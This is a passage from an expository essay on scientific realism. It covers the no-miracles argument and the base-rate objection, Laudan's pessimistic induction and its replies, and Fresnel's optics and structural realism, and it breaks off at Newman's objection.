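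The problem is less serious for particular discoveries. When physicists announced the discovery of the W particle, they had seen events that matched the theory's predictions, but other processes could have produced similar events. They could use other theories, which they had tested separately, to calculate how often that would happen. Magnus and Callender call arguments of this kind "retail" and arguments about all of mature science "wholesale", and recommend giving up the wholesale ones.

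### Attempts to do without a base rate

Psillos argues that it is sometimes right to ignore base rates. *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy* (Dyck 2023) examines his cases, which build on a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the story, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85 percent of the cabs are green and 15 percent are blue. A witness who identifies the color correctly 80 percent of the time says the cab was blue. The probability that it was blue is only 41 percent, because green cabs are much more common.

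Psillos suggests that a witness who knows this will say "blue" only when she is sure, so we can trust her more than her test score implies. Scientists who know that true theories are rare would be cautious in the same way. Dyck answers that caution lowers f, but the base rate still matters. Suppose cautious scientists accept every true theory and only 1 percent of false ones. If one theory in 1,000 is true, a theory they accept still has a probability of only about 0.09 of being true.

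Psillos also argues that a low base rate doesn't matter because truth explains success and falsity does not. Dyck applies this reasoning to the medical test, where illness explains a positive result and health does not. A doctor who concluded that everyone with a positive result was ill would still be wrong in about 98 percent of cases.

Another reply, from Psillos and Worrall, is that the no-miracles argument is an inference to the best explanation and has nothing to do with calculating probabilities. Nyström (2025), in *How to estimate the success chance of a scientific theory?*, reports Howson's answer that realists who give up probabilities can no longer say how well supported their view is. Dyck adds that someone who regularly raises her confidence in good explanations by more than Bayes's theorem allows can be led into a series of bets that each look fair to her at the time but together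 guarantee a loss. If she follows the theorem, she needs a base rate again.

Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that Howson treats theories as random draws from a population. Scientists choose which theories to test, and she takes the high success rate of those theories as evidence that scientists tend to choose true ones. Nyström and Dyck reply that this tendency does not guarantee any minimum base rate. If one theory in a million is true and scientists are fifty times better than chance at picking true ones, nearly all the theories they pick will still be false.

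Devitt argues in *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) that realists defend only "well-established" theories, so the share of true theories in general is irrelevant. The share among well-established theories may be much higher. But if theories become well established mainly by succeeding, that share already reflects their success, and it still depends on how many true and false candidates scientists started with.

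### Estimating the base rate from successes

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed in 2018 that the record of a whole field can supply the missing number. We can't count the true theories in a field, but we can try to count the successful ones. Let s be the share of tested theories that succeed. Some of them are true and some are false, so

s = t × b + f × (1 − b)

Solving this for the base rate gives

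b = (s − f) / (t − f)

Let t be 0.9 and f be 0.1 again, and suppose that 300 of the 1,000 theories tested in a field succeeded. If all 1,000 were false, we would expect only 100 successes. Replacing a false theory with a true one adds 0.8 to the expected number of successes, so the 200 extra successes suggest that 250 theories are true, a base rate of 0.25. About 225 of the true theories succeed, along with about 75 of the 750 false ones. A successful theory is then true with probability 225/300, or 0.75.

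The field's success rate was only 0.3 in this example. Dawid and Hartmann show that a successful theory is more likely true than false whenever s is more than twice f. But Dyck points out that s has to be calculated from all the theories scientists chose to test, not just the successful ones we remember. Magnus and Callender think nobody could count or fairly sample these theories. Nyström agrees that it is hard to say what counts as a theory, a success or a field, but he thinks a rough range for s may be enough.

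Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, questions whether the success of other theories is evidence about a new one. If some weather forecasters in ancient Greece had done fairly well, we would not have to expect the same of a newcomer. Nyström replies that the successes are evidence about the field the new theory comes from. If we think it equally likely that a tenth or a half of the theories in a field succeed, an untested theory has a 0.3 chance of success. If another theory from the field then succeeds, the higher rate becomes five times as probable as the lower one, and the untested theory's chance rises to 0.43. This assumes that we know of no relevant difference between the new theory and the others.

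Anti-realists can accept all of this and still reject the premise that f is low. The table shows what happens if we keep s at 0.3 and t at 0.9 and change only f:

| Chance that a false theory succeeds (f) | Estimated base rate | Probability that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

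Nyström concedes the point, defending the argument as valid but leaving it to realists to show that false theories rarely succeed. Dyck gives a reason to doubt that realists can show this. Scientists discard clearly inferior ideas before testing them, so the false theories they do test are better than most false theories and will succeed more often. Many successful theories have turned out to be false, which is some direct evidence about f.

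Boge gives another reason to think that f can be high. Nuclear physicists use contradictory models of the atomic nucleus. Some assume that its particles interact strongly and others that they hardly interact, and both kinds yield correct predictions. Suppose the theories in a field fall into ten equally large groups, and theories from different groups can't be true together. Then at most a tenth of the theories are true. If 30 percent of them succeed, at most 9 of those 30 percentage points come from true theories, so f is at least 0.23 and a successful theory has at most a 0.3 probability of being true. Nyström accepts this reasoning but sees it as evidence that f is high in such fields, not as a flaw in Dawid and Hartmann's method.

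Dieks, in *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, goes further by arguing that empiricists can hold that the scientific method produces theories that predict well, whether or not they are true. In that case t equals f, the likelihood ratio is 1, and success does not change the probability that a theory is true. Dawid and Hartmann's formula also fails, because the success rate would be the same however many theories were true, and the formula would divide by zero. It is hard to believe that t and f are exactly equal, since many carefully made theories fail, and a true theory combined with true assumptions would not. But realists need a large difference between t and f, and Dieks is right that the success of science does not by itself establish one.

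Dieks also reports Mario Alai's suggestion for setting a minimum base rate. We can check that instruments such as microscopes are reliable on things we can see, and then trust them on things we can't. Alai estimates that scientists can verify at least 2 percent of theoretical hypotheses in this way, and he proposes a prior probability of about 0.02. Dieks replies that we learn little from this about hypotheses that nobody can verify with instruments. Even if we accept the figure, one success with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the probability only to 0.16. A second, independent success with the same ratio would raise it to 0.62.

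### Adding evidence of stability

Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, considers a further kind of evidence, that a field has gone several decades without a major change of theory. He argues only for empirical adequacy, not for truth. If adequate theories always succeed and inadequate ones succeed a quarter of the time, success makes adequacy more likely than not only when its prior probability is above 1/5. (Sprenger prints 1/3, but his own inequality gives 1/5.)

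Sprenger then takes into account the number of satisfactory rivals to the theory, including those that nobody has thought of. If there are j rivals, he gives the theory a 1/(j + 1) chance of being adequate. He gives the field the same chance of staying stable, because the more rivals there are, the more likely scientists are to find one and switch to it. If the chance that the theory has no rivals is 0.01, his assumptions imply a prior probability of about 0.05 that it is adequate. Success alone raises this to 0.16, while success and long stability together raise it to 0.68.

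Stability is weaker evidence if scientists cling to their theories even when good rivals are available. Sprenger gets similar results when he assumes they are somewhat slow to switch, but most of the gain disappears if they are very reluctant. He concludes that the argument may be strong in one discipline and weak in another. Since he counts only rivals that make different predictions, his result gives no reason to infer truth rather than just empirical adequacy.

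### Why many successes can count for more than one

Howson's objection is strongest when a hypothesis has had only one success. Each further success can multiply the odds again, so enough of them will overcome any base rate above zero. Leader (2013), in *The No Miracles Argument*, quotes Popper's remark that it can't be an accident if a hypothesis is "again and again successful when tested in different circumstances". The different circumstances matter because closely connected successes may add almost nothing.

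Take a theory with a prior probability of 0.01, and suppose that a true theory succeeds in any application with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 3. Successes are independent if, once we know whether a theory is true, its success in one application does not change its chances in the next. At the other extreme, a theory that succeeds in one application is certain to succeed in the rest. The probability that the theory is true is then:

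| Number of successes | If they are independent | If they stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that after its first success, a false theory has a 0.6 chance of succeeding each time, while a true theory's chance stays at 0.9. Five successes then give a probability of 0.13.

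Drude's theory shows how easily we can overcount. It gives roughly the right Lorenz number for copper, silver and gold, but these are not three independent successes, because the same two errors cancel in every metal. (Overlapping benchmarks for AI systems raise the same problem.)

### Successes in different places

Menke argued in 2014 that we should consider how successes are distributed among rival theories. According to Dyck, Menke's example is the wave theory of light in the nineteenth century, which had several successes while its rivals had none. Lucky successes should be more scattered among the rivals. If each lucky success is equally likely to go to any of ten theories, the chance that three successes all go to the same theory is 1 in 100. Menke concludes that the base rate in nineteenth-century optics was high enough for the no-miracles argument to work.

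The pattern is good evidence that the wave theory had some advantage over its rivals, but the whole theory need not have been true to have that advantage. Laudan counts the wave theory as false because it says light travels through an ether, which doesn't exist. Boge doubts that a second success makes as much difference as Menke thinks, because the contradictory models of the nucleus each have several successes.

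William Whewell, a nineteenth-century historian and philosopher of science, was most impressed when a theory explained facts of a different kind from those it was devised to explain. He called this the consilience of inductions. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, accounts for the orbits of the planets and also for the precession of the equinoxes, an effect of the slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis. If a false theory fitted the orbits by luck, we would have no reason to expect it to fit the precession too. Successes of different kinds are therefore more nearly independent than successes of the same kind. Whewell believed that no theory with this kind of support had ever turned out to be false, but another of his main examples was the wave theory of light, which then held that light travels through an ether, an idea physicists later rejected.

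The best-known case of agreement between different methods concerns Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water. In the early twentieth century the French physicist Jean Perrin set out to determine it by studying tiny grains of resin suspended in water. The grains are more crowded near the bottom, just as air is denser near the ground. If collisions with molecules keep them suspended, then

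ln(n₀/n) = N × m × g × h / (R × T)

where n₀ is the number of grains counted at the bottom and n the number at height h. N is Avogadro's number, m is a grain's mass minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Perrin could measure everything except N, so he could calculate N.

He also calculated N from how far the grains wander in a given time, using a formula of Einstein's. Physicists could also estimate N without grains, by counting the particles that radium emits and measuring the volume of helium they form, or from how strongly air scatters blue light. Perrin collected about a dozen such results, and nearly all lay between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

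If there were no molecules, there would be no obvious reason for these calculations to give similar numbers. Suppose each result could then fall in any of ten powers of ten, with equal probability. The chance that four more methods would give the same power of ten as the first is 1 in 10,000. If the existence of molecules made the agreement practically certain, the agreement would raise the probability that molecules exist from 0.01 to 0.99. The choice of ten powers is arbitrary, but the calculation shows why a few methods can be enough if they are independent. Perrin's methods were not all independent, because both of his grain methods need the radius of the grains and assume that the grains have the same average energy of motion as gas molecules. The agreement with radioactivity is more impressive because the radioactivity calculation doesn't depend on the grains.

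Perrin's results support the claim that matter consists of molecules and that their number is within about 25 percent of the values he found. They do not show that the rest of the molecular theory of his day was true, and physicists later replaced its classical mechanics. Van Fraassen doesn't accept that the results establish even the claim about molecules. He thinks Perrin's achievement was to connect the theory's quantities to measurements that agree, which scientists want from any theory, whether or not they believe in molecules.

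### Rivals that succeed everywhere

So far every false theory has had the same 0.3 chance of success. Now suppose there is a false rival that succeeds in every application with probability 0.9, just like the true theory. Scientists don't know that it is false, and before any tests they give it a probability of 0.05. They give the true theory 0.01 as before, and the remaining 0.94 goes to theories that succeed with probability 0.3. If both the true theory and the rival succeed in n independent applications, the probability of the true theory is

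0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.94/3ⁿ)

After five successes, the true theory's probability is 0.16, compared with 0.71 without the rival. Each success raises the probabilities of the true theory and the rival by the same factor, so the rival remains five times as probable, and the true theory's probability can never exceed 0.01/0.06, or 1/6. Yet the rival raises the average chance of success among the alternatives to the true theory only from 0.30 to 0.33. A low average value of f therefore does not guarantee that many successes will make truth probable. Testing a theory in many applications eliminates false theories that succeed by luck, but not those that succeed systematically.

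Further applications help only if the rival does worse in them. If the true theory succeeds in an application where the rival had only a 0.3 chance, the true theory's maximum probability rises from 1/6 to 3/8. A second such success raises it to 9/14, more than one half.

Astronomers had long tested Ptolemy's system by checking the planets' positions in the sky, but Copernicus's system gave similar positions. In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the Moon. In Ptolemy's arrangement, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so it could never look nearly full. Galileo's observation did not decide between Copernicus and Tycho Brahe, who held that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. No observation could decide between Bohm's mechanics and elementary quantum mechanics. Scientists don't know which application would reveal a difference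 between a theory and a rival that nobody has thought of.

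## Successful theories that turned out false

The no-miracles argument works only if false theories rarely succeed, which can be checked against the historical record. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argued that the history of science contains many theories that were both successful and false. Philosophers call arguments of this kind the pessimistic induction, though they disagree about whether Laudan's own argument is an induction.

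### Laudan's list

Laudan counts a theory as successful if it has explained a variety of things and led to confirmed predictions. He keeps the standard loose because realists want to explain why science in general has worked, and much of science would not count as successful under a very strict standard.

He also assumes that a theory can't be approximately true unless its central terms refer to things that exist. If there were no genes, no theory of genes would be close to the truth, however well it predicted. He then lists twelve theories that he considers successful although, as far as we can now tell, many of their central terms refer to nothing:

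| Subject | Theories on Laudan's list |
|---|---|
| Astronomy and mechanics | crystalline spheres that carry the planets; circular inertia |
| Medicine and biology | the four humors; vital forces; spontaneous generation |
| Heat and chemistry | phlogiston; caloric; the vibratory theory of heat |
| Electricity and light | electrical effluvia; the electromagnetic ether; the optical ether |
| Geology | catastrophism, with a worldwide flood |

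Laudan thinks he could extend the list "ad nauseam". He guesses that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer, there are half a dozen successful ones whose terms mostly don't, but he gives no count to support this ratio.

Laudan also lists successful theories that were about real things but badly wrong. Until the 1960s, most geologists believed that continents do not move sideways. Continents exist, and Laudan regards the geology of that period as successful, but nobody would now call its account of continents nearly true. Theories about real things could also be unsuccessful, as when most chemists gave up the atomic theory in the eighteenth century because it worked so poorly.

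Realists often reply that their claim covers only mature sciences. Laudan answers that physics is mature if any science is, and that the electromagnetic and optical ethers were part of nineteenth-century mathematical physics.

### Which of them made novel predictions

Many realists count only novel predictions as impressive, and these theories differ greatly by that standard. The humoral theory attributed illness to an excess or shortage of any of four bodily fluids: blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. Physicians bled or purged patients to restore the balance. They credited the treatment if a patient recovered and said it had come too late if the patient died. Because the theory fit both outcomes, neither supported it. In Paris around 1830, the physician Pierre Louis compared pneumonia patients bled early with those bled late and found much less benefit than his colleagues expected.

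Supporters of the phlogiston theory thought that a metal was a compound of phlogiston and calx, the powder left when the metal burned and lost its phlogiston. Joseph Priestley believed that inflammable air, which we call hydrogen, was phlogiston or something very close to it. If so, calx heated in this gas should absorb it and become metal. In the early 1780s he used a lens to focus sunlight on lead calx in a vessel of inflammable air. Lead formed as the gas disappeared. Nobody had built the phlogiston theory to yield this result, so it was a novel success. Chemists now think the hydrogen took oxygen out of the calx and formed water. The theory did have trouble explaining why metals gain weight when they burn, since they were supposed to be losing phlogiston.

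Caloric was supposed to be a weightless fluid that made things hot. Its best success was in explaining the speed of sound. Newton had calculated a speed about 15 percent too low. In 1816 Pierre-Simon Laplace pointed out that a sound wave compresses air too quickly for the heat to escape. In his view, the compression released caloric hidden in the air, which raised the air's temperature and pressure and made the sound travel faster. The size of the correction depends on the ratio between two heat capacities of air, which physicists could measure without experiments on sound. With good measurements of this ratio, Laplace's formula gave a speed within a few percent of the observed one. This was partly accommodation, because he set out to remove a known discrepancy, but he did not adjust the ratio to fit the observed speed.

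The philosophers Timothy Lyons and Peter Vickers have since compiled new lists of false theories that had impressive successes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* reproduces them. Both lists omit the humoral theory but include phlogiston, caloric and the optical ether, which helped Augustin-Jean Fresnel explain how light bends around obstacles.

Vickers's list also includes a case of luck, the Titius-Bode law. Adding 4 to each of the numbers 0, 3, 6, 12, 24 and so on, then dividing by 10, gives roughly the planets' distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance. Astronomers had based the rule on the six planets they knew, none of which was at 2.8. The next number after Saturn's is 19.6, and in 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found the dwarf planet Ceres at 2.8. The rule then failed for Neptune,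 which is at 30 instead of the predicted 38.8, and astronomers know of no law of nature behind it.

So a realist who insists on novel predictions can strike the humoral theory from Laudan's list, but some false theories pass this test too.

### A generalization or a set of counterexamples

People read Laudan's argument in two ways. The first is as a generalization that because most successful past theories were false, most successful current theories are probably false too. The second is as a set of counterexamples that challenge only the link between success and truth.

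Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, prefers the second reading. If success is a reliable test for truth, then most of today's successful theories are true. Past theories differ from today's in important ways, so most of them are false. But many of those false theories were successful, so success is not a reliable test for truth. The argument assumes that today's theories are true only to derive a contradiction from the realist's premises. As Saatsi notes, its conclusion could hold even if every current theory were true.

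The generalization has two obvious weaknesses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. There is no agreed way to count theories, so the six-to-one ratio has no clear basis. The argument also ignores the evidence for each present theory. If a poor historical record were enough to judge present theories, biologists could learn nothing from fossils or genes about whether evolutionary theory is true.

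Most scientific realists claim only that successful theories are usually approximately true, so a few counterexamples don't refute them. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi compares this to the claim that birds usually fly, which kiwis don't refute. A single exception would be enough if realists claimed that every successful theory is approximately true, but to refute the weaker claim, critics have to show that exceptions are common.

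### Lewis's objection

Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argues that Laudan's cases don't show that success is an unreliable test of truth, even if most successful past theories were false. A test is reliable if few false theories pass it and few true ones fail. Whether most of the theories that pass are true also depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of all the theories tested that are true.

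Suppose true theories succeed with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, both in the past and today. Scientists consider 1,000 theories in each period, but true theories have become more common:

| Period | True theories | True and successful | False and successful | Share of successful theories that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 20 | 18 | 98 | 84% |
| Today | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

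Success is as good a test of truth for past theories as for present ones. It raised the probability that a past theory was true from 2 percent to 16 percent. A historian who looked only at the successful theories of the past would find that 84 percent were false and might conclude that success is a poor guide to truth. That historian would be ignoring the base rate, the same mistake Howson found in the no-miracles argument, but reaching the opposite conclusion.

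Lewis suggests that a better way to test the realist's claim is to take a random sample of false theories and see how many were successful. Saatsi doubts that anyone could do this, because it is unclear which false and unsuccessful theories belong in the sample. If we included every bad idea ever published, the success rate of false theories would fall and success would look like an excellent test of truth, even though the serious theories would be the same.

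Saatsi also points out that Lewis has to concede that the realist's inference would have been bad advice for most of history. In the example, a past scientist who believed every successful theory would have been wrong 84 percent of the time. To recommend the inference today, Lewis needs true theories to have become much more common. He thinks the evidence for this is that successful theories were once rare and are now common. In the table, 116 of the 1,000 past theories succeed, compared with 500 today. Saatsi does not believe that most current theories are successful in any demanding sense, and he suggests glancing through the *Journal of Mathematical Physics*.

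Lewis is right that a list of successful false theories can't measure how reliably success indicates truth. But his defense gives no reason to believe current theories unless realists can show that the present differs from the past.

### Counting theories in a field that keeps changing its mind

Marc Lange found another gap in the generalization in 2002. Saatsi illustrates it with a company whose board of ten directors has had 240 changes of membership in ten years. Nine of the directors may have been there the whole time while one seat kept changing hands, so a new director can't infer from the turnover that most of the board will soon be gone.

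The same could be true of theories. Suppose ten fields each accept one theory at a time. Nine each keep one true theory throughout, and the tenth goes through 24 false theories before it adopts its present one. At least 24 of the 34 theories these fields have accepted, or about 71 percent, are false. Yet at every moment, at least nine of the ten accepted theories were true. Lange concludes that the pessimist needs the stronger premise that at most times in the past, most of the theories scientists then accepted were false.

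Saatsi replies that this matters only for predicting which theories scientists will replace. The counterexample reading makes no such prediction. He adds that the no-miracles argument appeals only to a theory's success and not to how long it has lasted, so a pessimist can pool all successful theories. This second reply is less convincing, because someone assessing a theory from one of the nine stable fields knows which field it comes from and has no reason to ignore that information. A stable record can also count in a theory's favor, as Sprenger argued.

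### The growth of science

Fahrbach (2011), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, gives a reason to think that today's successful theories differ from those that were rejected. The number of scientists and the number of papers they publish have doubled every 15 to 20 years for about three centuries. Fahrbach estimates that scientists have done at least 80 percent of all scientific work since 1950. They rejected the theories on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when less than 5 percent of that work had been done. He argues that a sample from such a small and early part of science is poor evidence about the rest. He claims that practically all of our most successful theories have been stable since 1950, and that we should therefore expect them to remain stable.

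The geologists Laudan cites are a difficult case for this claim. They gave up the view that continents are fixed in place during the 1960s, well within the period Fahrbach considers. Fahrbach can answer that this view was never among the most successful theories, but then his claim depends heavily on how he decides which theories belong in that group.

Florian Müller objects that the amount of work is a poor measure of progress. Establishing a field's basic results usually takes much less effort than improving on them later, so twice as many papers need not mean twice as much success. Many papers also repeat similar tests of the same theory, and such successes add little.

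Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, thinks the advantage of today's scientists is only apparent. Someone in 1890 could have argued that most scientific work had been done since 1830 and that most of the theories from those years were still accepted. Many of those theories were rejected soon afterwards. The arithmetic supports Wray. If scientific work doubles every 20 years, the latest 60 years always contain seven eighths of all the work so far, so the growth rate alone cannot show that the present is special.

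The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Wray treats science as equally far from the truth at all times. By his reasoning, general relativity is as likely to be rejected as Aristotle's crystalline spheres were, although the evidence for it is far better. This reply is fair, but it relies on the quality of the evidence for general relativity and no longer on the number of papers. Fahrbach moves in this direction in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, arguing that today's best theories have had far more predictive success than any theory scientists have rejected.

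### Sampling theories at random

Mizrahi has tried to replace hand-picked examples with random samples. In 2013 he collected 124 theories from reference works and picked 40 at random. He judged that scientists accept 29 of them, have abandoned 6 and are still debating 5.

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi repeated the exercise with the things that theories describe. He found 1,046 entries in a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of modern science. In a random sample of 40, he counted 32 that scientists accept, such as electrons and enzymes, and 3 that they have abandoned: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis. He classed the other 5, including superstrings and the multiverse, as debated.

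Mizrahi's samples are random, but he drew them from the wrong population. Dictionaries of chemistry and physics are meant mainly to explain what scientists use now, so abandoned ideas are bound to be scarce in them. The entries also overlap, since "polar bond" and "covalent bonds" count separately, and he did not check whether each had been successful. His classifications are also open to question, since he lists jumping genes as debated although biologists have accepted them for decades.

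A deeper problem is that a theory may be false even though scientists now accept it, and whether accepted theories are true is the point in dispute. A chemist who sampled a dictionary in 1800 would have counted caloric among the accepted substances. A better study would draw entries at random from reference works of 1800, 1850 and 1900, pick out the successful theories, and count how many are still accepted. This would also test the premise that Lange says the pessimist needs.

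### Alternatives that nobody has thought of

In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, Kyle Stanford generalized about scientists instead of theories. He grants that present theories are more successful than past ones, which makes it risky to infer that present theories will fail because past ones did. But he thinks scientists are not much better at imagining alternatives than they used to be. Past scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence just as well and that later scientists accepted, so today's scientists are probably overlooking such alternatives too. If he is right, the truth is often not among the theories that scientists compare, as van Fraassen feared.

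One of Stanford's cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, called gemmules, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. This explained why children resemble their parents, and how changes to a parent's body could pass to its young, as Darwin thought they could. He assumed that something must travel from the parent's body to the offspring. According to Stanford, he never considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material, which the parent's body merely carries.

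Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested the theory by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colors. If the blood carried gemmules, the rabbits' young should have shown a mixture of features, but the rabbits bred true. Darwin answered that he had never claimed that gemmules travel in the blood. In 1875 Galton proposed an alternative that Darwin had missed, in which inherited material passes down a line of its own. August Weismann developed a similar idea, but he overlooked the possibility, now known to be correct, that almost every cell keeps the whole set of hereditary material. He thought that an embryo's dividing cells share it out, so that a muscle cell keeps only the part it needs.

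Many realists reply that today's scientists are better at finding alternative theories. Devitt argues that they have become much better at learning about unobservable things because their methods and instruments have improved. There are also far more of them, and a community can find alternatives that one person misses. It took only seven years for someone else to think of the alternative that Darwin missed. Stanford has answered that modern institutions may instead make scientists less likely to find alternatives, because peer review and competition for large grants discourage them from pursuing radical ideas.

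Neither realists nor their critics have measured how thoroughly scientists search for alternative theories, and the thoroughness probably varies by field. A biologist who wants to know which molecule carries a signal can often list the candidates and test them one by one, but nobody can list the possible theories of space and time. Darwin's theory of heredity shows that excellent scientists can overlook serious alternatives. But it made no impressive novel predictions, so it doesn't show that they overlook alternatives when a theory has passed the kind of test realists care about.

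According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an unknown alternative threatens realism only if it differs radically from the present theory. If the alternative keeps most of what the present theory implies about unobservable things, the present theory may still be approximately true.

### What the counterexamples establish

Generalizing from past theories to present ones requires a fair sample of past theories, which nobody has, and a reason to treat present evidence as no better than past evidence. Counterexamples such as Priestley's lead and Laplace's formula require neither to show that a theory can make a correct novel prediction even though its central substance does not exist. A few such predictions therefore don't justify believing a whole theory. But we can't tell from these cases how often this happens, so they can't show that success is no evidence of truth.

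Realists could still hope that the problem disappears when a theory has succeeded many times in many different applications. Newtonian mechanics is the hardest case for them. Physicists and engineers relied on it for two centuries, for purposes as different as predicting tides and finding Neptune, and in that time nobody worked out an alternative like Einstein's. But it was wrong about space and time, and in Einstein's theory no gravitational force pulls the planets toward the Sun.

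Newton's numerical predictions held up much better than his account of gravity. The closest point of Mercury's orbit shifts by about 574 arcseconds per century, and Newtonian mechanics attributes 531 of these to the pull of the other planets. Its errors are even smaller for most other planets. Two centuries of success on varied problems were good evidence that Newton's equations were accurate within limits that physicists could later state, but much weaker evidence that he was right about what gravity is.

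## Crediting only the parts of a theory that produced its success

Newton's equations lasted better than his account of gravity, and many realists think most successful theories are similarly mixed. They defend selective realism, the view that a theory's success supports only the parts that produced it. On this view, a discarded theory, such as one on Laudan's list, counts against realism only if the parts that produced its success were false. Selective realists disagree about how to identify those parts. Their standard test case is Augustin-Jean Fresnel's theory of light.

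### Fresnel's theory of light

Fresnel held that light consists of waves in the ether, an elastic medium that fills all space. In 1818 he entered his wave theory for a prize of the French Academy of Sciences. To calculate the brightness at a point, he treated every place the light had reached as the source of a new small wave, and added up the small waves arriving at that point. These waves strengthen one another when they arrive in step and cancel when they arrive out of step.

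Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, noticed that Fresnel's theory had a strange consequence, which was that the center of a small round disc's shadow should be as bright as if the disc were not there. Every point on the disc's edge is equally far from that center, so waves that pass just outside the edge arrive there in step. According to Worrall, in *Miracles, Pessimism and Scientific Realism*, most of Fresnel's peers thought this refuted the theory, until François Arago did the experiment and found the bright spot. Worrall adds that the real history was less clear-cut than this well-known story.

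A few years later Fresnel worked out how much light a surface such as glass reflects. Light vibrates across its direction of travel. Take light that vibrates at right angles to the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays. Let i be the angle between the incoming ray and a line perpendicular to the surface, and r the corresponding angle for the ray inside the glass. If the incoming wave has amplitude 1, the reflected wave R and the transmitted wave T, then Fresnel's assumptions amount to two equations:

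- The vibration does not jump at the surface: 1 + R = T
- No energy disappears there: (1 − R²) × cos i / sin i = T² × cos r / sin r

The energy of a wave is proportional to the square of its amplitude. The sines come from Fresnel's assumption that the ether is denser in glass, so that a wave of a given amplitude carries more energy there. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

(1 − R) × cos i / sin i = (1 + R) × cos r / sin r

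and solving this for R gives

R = −sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

The minus sign means that the reflected wave is upside down. For light that vibrates within the plane of the rays, Fresnel found

R = tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

If light strikes ordinary glass at 45 degrees, r is about 28 degrees, and the glass reflects about 9 percent of the energy of the first kind of light and less than 1 percent of the second. When i is about 56 degrees, i and r add up to 90 degrees and the tangent in the denominator becomes infinite. The glass then reflects none of the second kind, which is why polarizing sunglasses can block glare.

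Only a solid resists the sideways motion that such waves need, so Fresnel's ether had to be an elastic solid, even though the planets move through it without slowing down. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell explained light as waves of electric and magnetic force, and physicists later derived Fresnel's equations from Maxwell's. In this derivation, R is the strength of an electric field instead of the distance that bits of ether move. This field doesn't jump at the surface either, and its energy is also proportional to the square of its strength, so each step of the calculation above still holds.

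Philosophers often describe this as a change from an ether to a field that needs no ether. Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, calls that history "badly distorted", because Maxwell and his followers kept the ether until Einstein's work of 1905. Physicists eventually gave up the ether but still use Fresnel's equations.

### Believing the equations

In 1989 Worrall proposed structural realism, the view that we should believe the equations of successful theories and suspend judgment about the nature of what they describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes his claim that this gives us "the best of both worlds". On this view, Fresnel's equations were right, which explains his success without a miracle. He was wrong only about the ether, so the history of science doesn't undermine belief in the equations of successful theories.

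Worrall took the idea from Henri Poincaré, who wrote that the true relations between things are "the only reality we can attain". *Against All Likelihood* (2026) quotes the same passage to argue that we should try to learn the world's laws, relations and mechanisms rather than objects, states or predictions.

Fresnel's equations are an unusually favorable case, because Newton's survive only as approximations and the phlogiston theory had no equations to keep. Scientists can also keep an equation after rejecting what it was thought to describe, and that alone doesn't make the old theory partly true. A weight bouncing on a spring and a current in a simple circuit obey the same equation, but a theory of springs isn't partly true of circuits. Stemeroff (2022) argues that keeping a structure supports realism only if the old and new theories both represent the same reality accurately in some sense.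 Otherwise, scientists may keep old equations just because they are convenient.

### Newman's objection

Bertrand Russell held an extreme form of structural realism in 1927. He thought that we can know nothing about physical objects except the mathematical properties of the relations between them (Frigg and Votsis 2011). For example, we might know that a relation is transitive, meaning that if a has it to b and b has it to c, then a has it to c. But we could not know whether the relation was "heavier than", "earlier than" or something else.

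The mathematician Max Newman showed that this leaves almost nothing to know (Newman, 1928, *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*). His argument applies to any claim that some relation with a given structure exists. Suppose a theory claims only that some relation puts three unobservable things in order. We can order a spoon, a shoe and the Moon by defining a relation that holds from the spoon to the shoe, from the spoon to the Moon, from the shoe to the Moon, and in no other case. We can do the same for any three things, so the theory's claim is true whenever there are three unobservable things.

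The same construction works for any structure. Suppose that, according to a theory, some relation arranges n things in a certain pattern. We can number any n things and define a relation that holds between two of them exactly when the pattern connects their numbers. In logic, any set of pairs is a relation, so this one exists whatever the things are like. The theory therefore implies only that there are at least n things.

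Real theories also make claims about what we can observe. To state the structure of such a theory, philosophers use a method that Frank Ramsey invented, in which "something" replaces every theoretical term. Fresnel's theory becomes the claim that there is something whose vibrations obey certain equations and whose squared amplitude gives the brightness we see. Ketland extends the objection to these sentences in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013):

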